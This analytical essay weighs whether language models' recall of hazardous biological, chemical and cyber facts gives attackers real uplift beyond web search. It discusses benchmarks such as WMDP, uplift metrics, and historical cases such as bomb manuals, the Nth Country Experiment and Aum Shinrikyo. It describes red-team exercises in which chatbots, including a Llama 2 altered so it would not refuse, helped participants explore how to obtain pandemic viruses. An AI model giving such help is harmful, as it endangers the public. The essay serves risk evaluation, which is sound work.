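# Does a language model's recall of harmful facts help people who mean harm?

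## The two arguments, and what uplift means

A language model learns facts from its training text, and some of those facts concern pathogens, toxic chemicals, computer intrusion and crime. Researchers measure how much of this material a model holds with a knowledge test, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually multiple choice, that a computer scores. A widely used one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Such a test measures recall, which is a model's ability to state a fact from its training without looking it up.

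Suppose a new model answers most of the questions correctly. One careful reader takes the score as a warning, because a person planning an attack needs knowledge and now has a fluent source of it. Another replies that the answers are in textbooks and a search engine would have found them, so the attacker is no better off than before. Both accept the score, but they disagree about what changes when someone with bad intentions and no special training gets the model in addition to a web browser.

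The disagreement appears in developers' own documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model's results on the chemistry part of WMDP, and adds that a forced-choice score does not directly establish how much a model could help with real chemical misuse. On biology, it concludes that Beam's contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning compared with models whose parameters anyone can already download.

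### Extra risk, compared with what

That conclusion depends on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to the risk that exists without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it for open-weight models as the added danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow, and proposed a six-step framework for assessing it. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise argues that a model adds very little risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, and that most evaluations still do not measure models against that baseline.

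How much uplift a model appears to give can depend on what it is compared with. A model may add a lot to what the web offers but almost nothing to what last year's downloadable models offer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which nobody objects to the added risk from each release because it is small, but the increases can add up to a large one. It recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first.

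The natural way to test whether recall helps an attacker is to compare against the internet-only baseline, meaning the results of people who may use the web but no language model. Such a group is getting harder to assemble. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in, and that people in the comparison group can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Using AI in either way makes this group more like the group given the model, so a trial will tend to understate what the model adds.

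### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is the gain in a person's chance of completing a task from having a model on top of what the person already has. With the web as the baseline it is a subtraction, where P stands for probability:

uplift = P(success with model and web) − P(success with web)

Some researchers divide instead, and report how many times likelier success becomes:

uplift ratio = P(success with model and web) ÷ P(success with web)

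The two can give opposite impressions, as a pair of invented tasks shows.

| Task | Web only | Model and web | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point | 2.0 | 10 |
| Easier | 40% | 60% | 20 percentage points | 1.5 | 200 |

Measured as a ratio, the model's effect is larger on the hard task, where it doubles the chance of success. But it produces twenty times as many additional successes on the easier task. The difference in success rates is usually the better figure for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. Even a small difference can matter greatly if a single success could kill thousands of people.

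*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates earlier studies. Some reported uplift as a difference between average scores, and others as a ratio: 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.70 for its Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.16 for the accuracy of novices (people with little or no training in the field) in a 2026 study. A ratio of 4.16 could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, so readers also need the starting figure.

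Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A paper from RAND, a US research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. Anthropic has a similar focus but no methodological definition, and OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model. The guidelines also note that "uplift" suggests improvement, although the effect in a trial can be zero or negative. For example, a model that gives confident wrong answers may leave its user worse off than a web search would.

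*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and hard to measure, partly because a sensible measure of success depends on the attacker researchers have in mind, including that attacker's resources and aims. An uplift figure is therefore specific to a particular group of people, task, model and baseline. The same model can give novices a large uplift and specialists none.

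### Knowing, telling, finding out and doing

A sentence such as "the model knows how to make a weapon" can mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings.

- The model knows the fact. Knowledge tests measure this.
- The model will give the fact to a person who asks for a harmful purpose. Refusal tests measure this, and Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LJ-Bench*, cover 76 types of crime with one.
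- The user could have found and understood the fact anyway. Only a comparison with people who do not have the model can settle this.
- The user can act on the fact. Acting takes materials, equipment, time and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models and separately measured their chemical and biological knowledge, their resistance to harmful requests, and how usable their content was when they complied. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance. The measures correlated only weakly to moderately, with coefficients between about 0.33 and 0.56, and the true values are uncertain because the sample was so small. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, while the trend in resistance differed between families.

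Jin and colleagues write that "knowledge alone overstates risk," since a model may have learned a fact and still refuse to give it. They measured only the model's output and used software in place of a human attacker, so they did not test what a person would have found on the web or whether anyone could have used the content. *SciHazard* (2026), a newer test of 3,000 questions in twelve disciplines, replaces what it calls "isolated knowledge recall" with realistic misuse requests. These are closer to what an attacker would want from a model, but the test has the same limit because it involves no human attackers.

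### The argument from tests

The argument for treating a high score as a warning starts from the fact that knowledge is one of several things an attack requires. Most of that knowledge used to be held by a small number of specialists. A model explains it in plain language to anyone who asks, so more people can meet the knowledge requirement, and some of them will mean harm. A knowledge test measures how much of this knowledge a model has, so if scores rise from one model to the next, there is more reason for concern.

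Two 2023 papers from the group of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the argument its early form. Both are now dated, because the models they used are far behind current ones. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour exercise in an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science asked chatbots, including GPT-4, for help working out how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses, explained in outline how laboratories obtain such material, and pointed to published protocols and possible sources of supplies and outside help.

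Soice and colleagues concluded from this that as soon as scientists credibly identified agents able to cause a pandemic, models would make those agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They acknowledged that the chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process, and they described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, and they could use search engines on their own devices during the hour. Because no group worked without chatbots, it is unknown how much of what the students reported at the end came from the models.

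*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which seventeen people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, tried to find out how a terrorist could obtain a historical pandemic virus. They used the ordinary version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and a version that other developers had altered so that it would no longer refuse. The ordinary version refused nearly all openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer.

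After one to three hours, no participant had all the information needed for any route, though one came very close. The models' invented citations and false statements slowed participants considerably. In the authors' tests, the altered model could guide a user through the most accessible route in 30 minutes, provided the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A novice would find this hard, because spotting the errors takes some of the expertise the model is supposed to supply.

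Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about future models, however, which they wrote would cross the threshold at which open release does more harm than good. They thought models at the time had arguably not crossed it. A control group in 2023 could have provided evidence about this forecast but could not have settled it.

### The counter-argument

A blogger who writes as 1a3orn soon replied with the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), which a number of AI researchers shared, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. 1a3orn traced the biological-risk citations in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper, which argued that some highly capable models could be too dangerous to release openly. A surprising number of those citations led back to the classroom exercise at MIT.

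1a3orn asked for two kinds of evidence from anyone who calls a model dangerous. Under the "principle of substitution", they should show that the model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. For example, keeping a model from explaining gunpowder protects nobody, since encyclopedias and even a novel explain it. Under the "blocker principle", they should show that lack of information is a significant obstacle to doing harm. For atomic bombs, the chief obstacle is getting refined uranium, which governments can control without censoring physics textbooks.

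The argument against knowledge tests is that a model contributes only what a person gets from it beyond other sources. If the person can find a fact by searching, a model that recalls it adds only a little convenience. Where the hard part of an attack is obtaining materials or manufacturing, even a fact that was difficult to find would change little.

Invented numbers show how the two principles work together. Suppose half of all would-be attackers with web access get the information right, and 2% of those manage everything else. The overall chance of success is then 1%. A model that raises the first figure to 90% brings the overall chance to 1.8%, which is a relative increase of 80% but a difference of only 0.8 percentage points. Substitution is the claim that the first figure is already close to 100% without a model, which would leave almost nothing to gain. The blocker principle concerns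 the second figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies it to biological attacks: the hardest stage limits success over the whole chain, so large gains at the information stages may hardly affect real risk unless later stages become easier too. The overall chance rises further if a model also helps at the later stages, for instance by explaining why an experiment failed.

The essay is stronger as criticism than as evidence. 1a3orn was right that neither of Esvelt's papers had a comparison group limited to the web. But the claim that a non-expert could easily have found most of the alarming material rests on "a handful of Google searches". Those searches didn't test what novices could find either, because 1a3orn had just read the papers and knew what to look for.

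1a3orn also rewrote a passage from Gopal and colleagues, replacing language models with "Google search", and observed that few people would accept the result as grounds for outlawing search engines. This is a reason not to impose a ban, but it doesn't show that search engines added no risk, since people may have judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Congress, in testimony that 1a3orn quotes, that certain steps need knowledge that is neither on Google nor in textbooks, and that AI systems could fill in some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". 1a3orn objected that no outsider could see the data behind this claim. Public knowledge tests cannot supply the missing evidence, because test writers deliberately avoid such material. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the WMDP chemistry questions as covering prerequisite or neighbouring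 knowledge and excluding anything considered too sensitive to publish. The objection that the information is freely available is therefore strongest against the questions that outsiders can inspect.

### What free availability leaves open

A published fact helps only people who can use it. Suppose someone with no mechanical training wants to rebuild an old car engine, and every fact they need is in print. They must find the right page, which is difficult without knowing what the part is called. Several guides disagree, and they must select the only one that suits this engine. They must then combine pieces of the answer from the manual, the parts catalogue and an old forum thread. They also need the manual explained, because it is written in a mechanic's vocabulary. If the engine does not start, someone has to work out which step went wrong and correct it.

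A search engine finds information fairly well but leaves most of the other work to the reader. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an overview of the risks, proposes that language models can do more, because they draw on several sources at once and fit the explanation to what the user already knows. It does not settle how much better they are at this than search engines. Gopal and colleagues gave much the same answer to the objection that their participants could have looked everything up. They claimed only that models simplify the information and put it in one place, not that it is unobtainable elsewhere.

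This weakens both the argument from tests and the reply to it. In a multiple-choice question, the examiner has already found the topic, selected what matters and printed the right answer among the options. Jin and colleagues treat a score on such questions as an upper limit on what a model could recall without seeing the options. Explaining the fact to a beginner, or noticing that the beginner has misunderstood, is a separate ability. It is surely related to recall, since a model that has the facts wrong cannot reliably correct anybody, but a score does not show how closely.

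Correcting also depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. The overview gives the example of knowing how to hold a pipette, but its author was unsure how much such skills matter in biological research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts, but also cites an analysis that says researchers have overstated these barriers.

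If easy access through a chatbot makes a project look manageable, more people may try it, an effect the uplift formula leaves out. Gopal and colleagues wrote, "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, going from 100 attempts to 200 raises the expected number of successes from one to two, even though nobody's own chance has improved. 1a3orn replied that online videos, textbooks and community workshops could create the same impression of ease. A trial that assigns participants a task can't measure whether more people would try, because its organisers choose who makes the attempt.

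## What published instructions did for attackers before language models

Instructions for making weapons were in print for decades before chatbots could supply them, and by the 1990s they were also online. That period partially tests the claim that a model adds little by repeating what is freely available. If attackers had mainly lacked information, many people should have read the instructions and succeeded. A few did so with ordinary bombs, but even organisations with money and trained staff mostly fell short of their aims with biological weapons.

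### Bomb manuals and bombings

After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on spreading bomb-making information for criminal purposes. Congress dropped the ban from its 1996 anti-terrorism act and told the Attorney General to study the matter instead. The US Department of Justice (1997) assigned the study to a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF).

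The committee had no trouble finding instructions. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications mostly about explosives and other weapons. The FBI's explosives unit held about 48 underground titles, all easy to buy, and one committee member found more than 110 texts through a single website. Manuals for soldiers, farmers and engineers contained equally useful material. Even *Reader's Digest* had described a murderer's bombs in detail in a story about the hunt for him.

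The department was less sure how much this material had contributed to crime. In many of its cases, the evidence was that investigators had found manuals among a suspect's belongings, which the department called circumstantial. For example, people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had such manuals, and the department inferred that the conspirators had consulted them. The evidence was stronger in a few others. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted that he had worked from the *Reader's Digest* article, and a man who committed murder with a bomb had built it using a Marine Corps training manual. Members of a Minnesota anti-tax group learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make a poison, but the FBI arrested them before they used it.

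ATF figures covering 1985 to June 1996 include at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings in which investigators recovered literature that suspects had taken from the internet. This count doesn't show how often the literature made a difference, because investigators could recover it whether or not the suspect had needed it. Suppose police find manuals in the homes of 60 bombers. If 40 of them could have managed without one, the manuals made the difference in only 20 cases.

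The FBI recorded an almost fourfold rise in bombing incidents between 1984 and 1994. The department acknowledged that it had "no empirical data" on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. It still expected instructions to keep playing a significant role in terrorism.

Many of the instructions may also have been poor. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* (1997), which opposed restrictions, described the explosives recipes online as "usually incomplete or otherwise erroneous". Following them could be dangerous. The department reported that two children in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, suffered bad burns while trying something they had found on the internet.

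Congress eventually passed a law against distributing bomb-making instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it applies to people who intend the instructions to further a federal crime of violence, or who know that the recipient intends to use them for one. It doesn't apply to publishers without such intent or knowledge, so it did little to make the information scarce.

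### A nuclear design from open literature

The US Department of Justice knew of no working nuclear device built from published information, but it knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to detonate a nuclear device. About half of the threats contained sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers.

Thirty years earlier, a few physicists had gotten much further using the public literature. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began the Nth Country Experiment. The "Nth country" was whichever country might next acquire the bomb. The experiment tested whether capable physicists who had never worked on weapons could produce a credible design without secret information.

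According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, participants David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They used literature published since 1945 on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors, along with a 1960 policy report on the spread of nuclear weapons. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb could work.

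*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) put the total effort at three person-years over two and a half years. Almost half of that effort went on the final report and other paperwork. The designers submitted their final design in December 1966, and the laboratory's weapons experts then assessed how it would perform. Dobson later recalled hearing that the design, which nobody built, would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

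The experiment is good evidence that public literature can replace secret literature for someone able to use it, at least in designing a weapon. It is much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory deliberately left the production of nuclear material, engineering and fabrication out of the experiment. According to the National Security Archive, Livermore estimated that facilities to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, and need several hundred staff. The Archive still regards access to this material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. 1a3orn used much the same example for the blocker principle.

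The designers also had more ability and more help than most readers of published material. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, James Frank, who had coordinated the technical questions, suggested not. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also ask laboratory staff for unclassified calculations and experiments, which is more help than they could have got from a library. But the designers thought they could have finished a simpler type of weapon much sooner, so a government in a hurry may need less time than they took.

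### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world, had resources that few readers of a manual could match. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton led a multi-year study of how it developed biological and chemical weapons, reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The researchers interviewed leading members, some of them on death row, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early part of the project. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology.

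The biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult released large amounts of material at several places in Japan, apparently without harming anyone. Members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The chemical programme did kill people when members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains in 1995. Twelve people died and an estimated six thousand sought medical attention, according to US government figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*.

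When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, presented the study, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", according to the Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). On this account, written instructions helped the cult's chemists a good deal because they already had the training to follow them. The biologists had trouble because they lacked tacit knowledge, and their leader had little experience of working with bacteria.

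But lack of skill is only one possible explanation. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful organism, and he blames its bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. Even if it had obtained one, he thinks it would probably have failed at any of several later points. When any one of several obstacles would have stopped a project, we can't tell from its failure how much each one mattered. A more careful group might have avoided some of the cult's mistakes.

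### What readers could not learn from a page

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, disputed the common view that Islamist terrorists could learn what they needed online, without training camps or practical experience. He distinguished abstract technical knowledge (*techne*) from practical knowledge gained through experience (*mētis*). Online documents are a good source of *techne*, but Kenney argued that an attacker also needs *mētis* and that the internet is an unreliable way to get it.

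Governments with far larger budgets had a similar problem. For *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used archives and long interviews with scientists from the former US and Soviet programmes. She also compared those programmes with the ones run by Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, according to Adalja's *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). She found that developing biological weapons was slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely produced the expected results however much a government spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work depends heavily on specialised knowledge.

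In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which shares its main title with the book, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a programme's success depends on more than the skill of individual scientists. It also depends on how managers organise the work and whether staff can learn from one another. Secrecy makes such learning harder, because scientists in a covert programme cannot freely share what they know. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, reaches much the same conclusion, that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

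Some researchers disagree about which stage is hardest. According to Adalja, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the idea that a programme's first stage, acquisition, is the most crucial. Bleek concluded from the case of Aum Shinrikyo that obtaining a harmful agent is probably the greatest hurdle for terrorists, and spreading it a secondary one. Both could be right, since a state can get things through official channels that a cult has to steal or find.

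The state programmes are also an imperfect guide to what a small group would need. Governments wanted weapons that an army could produce in quantity, store and rely on. A terrorist satisfied with a single attack could accept much worse results, and so may face less difficulty than the states did.

### The attempts nobody recorded

All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody noticed and investigated, which are not a fair sample of the people who tried. Suppose 500 people try to follow a manual. If 450 give up unnoticed and the police investigate the other 50, 25 of whom have a working device, police files would show a success rate of 50%, when the true rate was 5%. The files can also understate success, because the police can't find out whether a bomber they never identify used a manual, and an early arrest makes it impossible to say whether a plot would have worked.

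Aum Shinrikyo is an example of investigators paying more attention to success than to failure. Japanese authorities concentrated on the group's chemical programme because it had caused casualties. Bleek writes that apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme before Danzig's study. Police had collected samples after neighbours complained about one of the biological releases, but they did not test them until after the subway attack. Without that attack, the biological programme might never have come to light, and researchers would then lack the best-known example of a group with money and scientists failing with biological weapons.

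There are also very few cases. Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. The other was the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. The record shows that not everyone with the instructions could carry out such an attack, but it is far too small to give a success rate or to show how that rate changes when people get better information.

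### Asking a question

A reader who gets stuck can't ask a manual what went wrong. In 1996 a member of an online discussion group complained that he had nearly blown his arms off following a recipe posted there. The US Department of Justice reprinted the reply, which told him to stop whining and not to cook at home next time. He had found the information easily but had nobody willing to help him use it.

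The Livermore physicists had expert help, but under unusually strict rules. They had to put every technical question in writing, and staff answered only what they asked. Dobson and colleagues compare this to a local who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the driver is heading the wrong way. The physicists felt that much of the difficulty was working out what to ask. Early on, they put off some requests and never made others because they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary". Frank thought they had missed the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their ideas to other specialists.

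A patient language model could ease several of these difficulties. It could suggest questions the user had not thought of, and people may be less embarrassed to show their ignorance to a machine. Someone who has to keep a project secret could also consult it in place of a colleague. The failures of people who had only manuals are therefore poor evidence that a model would add nothing. Many of them had the printed fact and still could not use it, which suggests that print is not a complete substitute for the model.

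They don't show that an adviser would be enough, either. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Her historical work partly supports this view, but the programmes she studied had no such adviser, so it remains a prediction. How far it holds depends on how much of a skilled worker's know-how a model can put into words and whether a beginner can describe a failed attempt well enough to get useful advice.

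## What knowledge tests ask, and what a score shows

People who got stuck while following a manual had nobody to ask, but a language model might be able to answer their questions. Knowledge tests measure only whether the model answers questions correctly, because no novice takes part in them. How well a score indicates risk depends partly on which questions the test's writers were willing to publish, and partly on how often a model can choose the right answer without knowing the fact.

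### How experts wrote the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. The group wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge, because developers kept most of their own tests private, and a way to check whether researchers had removed such knowledge from a model.

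The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through. A cyberattack, for example, runs from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in. The writers then looked for questions an attacker might face at each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

The question writers avoided asking for the most dangerous facts, because publishing a collection of them would help attackers. Instead they wrote proxy questions, which cover nearby, less sensitive material. Some cover a precursor, meaning something a person would learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge. Others cover a related fact in the same subject, or one component of a larger whole, such as one part of a malicious program. Similarly, an examiner could find out who is likely to be able to rebuild an engine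 by asking what its parts are for. The method works if models that do well on the proxy questions also tend to know the material the writers left out.

The coverage is uneven. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 test general chemical knowledge. Where the biology questions cover how an attacker might release an agent, they draw mainly on the history of biological weapons, because the question writers chose not to add anything about releasing agents that could cause a pandemic.

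### What the sensitivity filter removes

Li and colleagues dropped every question that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement of the first release, likewise says the public set leaves out the questions reviewers judged especially hazardous.

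A filter like this favours public facts. An expert deciding whether a question is safe to publish will consider how much it would help an attacker, and so will keep questions whose answers are already easy to find and remove those whose answers few people know. The remaining questions therefore tend to be ones that a person could answer without a model. Li and colleagues write that some of the biology topics consist mainly of knowledge that people with little skill can "readily obtain through routine online sources".

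Li and colleagues used the discarded questions to check whether the proxies work. They gave Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, 122 sensitive biology questions that they had kept private. The model scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove its hazardous knowledge. They concluded that the public questions are a reasonable proxy.

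This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one small model and, with only 122 questions, a score is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way. An awkward implication is that many of the sensitive questions probably had public answers, since a small model that learned from public text could answer them about as often as the other questions.

### Three other designs

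LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether AI systems could be useful assistants in biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover general tasks such as interpreting figures and working with genetic sequences. For each of the 108 questions in one part, ProtocolQA, the writers put an error into a published laboratory procedure and asked which correction would make it work (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, 2025).

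Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed such tests for the research institute Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They doubt that errors inserted by a test writer resemble those in real laboratories. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is harder to dismiss in this way. Its questions are about problems that arise in virology laboratories, and many rely on tacit knowledge. The writers tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the internet. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A novice with web access is unlikely to do better, so a model that answers correctly is probably providing more than that novice could find by searching.

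The experts' score of 22.1% is better than guessing, although it looks worse. They saw lists of statements and had to select all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. With five statements, a person guessing blindly would succeed once in 32 attempts, and an expert who judged four of the five correctly would get no credit. Ho and Berg add that the questions are close to the limits of what experts agree on, so some of the virologists' "wrong" answers may have been reasonable.

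LJ-Bench, from Tseng and colleagues, instead tests whether a model refuses to answer questions about committing crimes. They wrote its 630 questions by hand, based on California's criminal law and the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have used. The questions cover 76 types of crime, including arson, phishing and money laundering, and earlier tests had given little coverage to 41 of them. They ask how someone might prepare a crime, where and when to commit it, and how to make its effects worse.

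Tseng and colleagues put the questions to 16 models, using various methods of getting past refusals. This tests whether a model answers rather than what it knows, so a model that answers readily may still get the facts wrong. The test also doesn't compare the answers with what a person could find on the web, a comparison that matters for crimes as widely discussed as phishing.

### Correcting for guessing

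On a four-option test, someone who knows nothing will get about a quarter of the questions right. If a person or model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score is:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

Rearranging this gives the share known:

*k* = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

A score of 85% therefore becomes (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. How much uplift this implies depends on what people could do without the model. If people with a search engine score 0.78 after the same correction, the gap is only 0.02, and even that might come from the choice of questions. The uncorrected scores differ by 1.5 percentage points, while on a test as long as WMDP's biology part, a score of 85% is uncertain by about two points either way.

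If people with a search engine scored only 0.40, the same model score would leave a gap of 0.40. Readers can't tell which of these situations applies from the model's score alone. The comparison also doesn't account for time, and people might need an hour to answer what the model answers in seconds.

The formula assumes that anyone who doesn't know an answer picks at random, but WMDP's answer options contain clues. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. A test-taker who knew no biology but always chose the longest option would appear, after the correction, to know 23% of the material. Options such as "all of the above" are also usually correct when they appear, and a small Google model tended to pick them regardless of the other options.

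*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested for such shortcuts by showing three models the answer options without the questions. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, or 32%. Blind guessing would have made all three right on about 20 questions if they guessed independently, or about 318 if they always made the same guess. Some of the 405 may reflect real knowledge, since a well-informed model can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four. The researchers still removed them all, leaving a stricter version of 868 questions.

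People can use the same clues, so the clues distort a comparison between a person and a model less than they distort either score. Contamination, where test questions or close copies appear in a model's training text, can raise only the model's score. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that it can make a model look more capable than it is. WMDP has been public since 2024, so later models may have seen its questions and answers. A model that has memorised them does know those facts, but its score is no longer a good guide to whether it knows the related facts that the questions are meant to represent.

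### Right answers that a novice could not use

Amazon hired Nemesys Insights to examine its Nova Premier model. The firm left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. It gave the model 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each response for accuracy, completeness and safety, according to Krishna and colleagues.

When the model answered directly, its answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. A specialist can often fill in what an answer leaves out, but a novice may not notice that anything is missing.

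Multiple-choice tests can't detect this problem, because choosing the right option earns full marks. They also can't measure the physical side of tacit knowledge. Some novices do get useful answers from models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models beat expert baselines on several tests, but those tests were done on a computer and required no lab work.

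### Scores over time

Models' scores on these biology and chemistry tests rose quickly. Ho and Berg combined developers' own reports with results from Justen (2025) and from a 2025 benchmarking study by Dev and colleagues at RAND. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. By June 2025, the best models scored clearly above the experts on most of the tests and were approaching full marks.

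The WMDP scores below come from Li and colleagues for Zephyr-7B and GPT-4, from Krishna and colleagues for Nova Premier, and from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) for Llama 4 Maverick on cybersecurity. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing. The testers used different set-ups, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
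|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% (0.52) | 45.8% (0.28) | 44.0% (0.25) |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% (0.76) | 64.7% (0.53) | 55.3% (0.40) |
| Nova Premier | 84% (0.79) | 66% (0.55) | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | – | 70.5% (0.61) |

WMDP's biology questions are saturated enough that they barely separate two models with clearly different scores on another test. Nova Premier scored only two percentage points higher on them than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but 14 points higher on ProtocolQA (48% versus 34%).

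Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025. The chemistry and cybersecurity scores in the table leave more room for improvement, but neither Nova Premier nor Llama 4 Maverick was the strongest model of its time.

The Virology Capabilities Test was the exception. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. Anthropic had called the test saturated because its model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since a test can still distinguish between models long after they outscore people. But the o3 result dates from mid-2025, and later models may have come much closer to the maximum score.

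A model could outscore a biologist who answers from memory and still recall only facts that a web search would find, so beating experts doesn't show that a model gives people anything they couldn't get from the web. The virology result is more informative because the experts in that test could search the web.

### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous. Li and colleagues had similarly argued that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but that one with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into a workable sequence of steps.

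Suppose that half of a group of 200 models would add serious risk. Of the 100 risky models, 95 score high, because it is hard to help an attacker without knowing the subject. Of the 100 harmless models, 60 also score high, because general scientific knowledge is enough. Of the 155 high scorers, 61% are risky, not much more than the 50% in the whole group, while only 11% of the 45 low scorers are. If the test saturates and every model scores high, the score can't help distinguish risky models from harmless ones.

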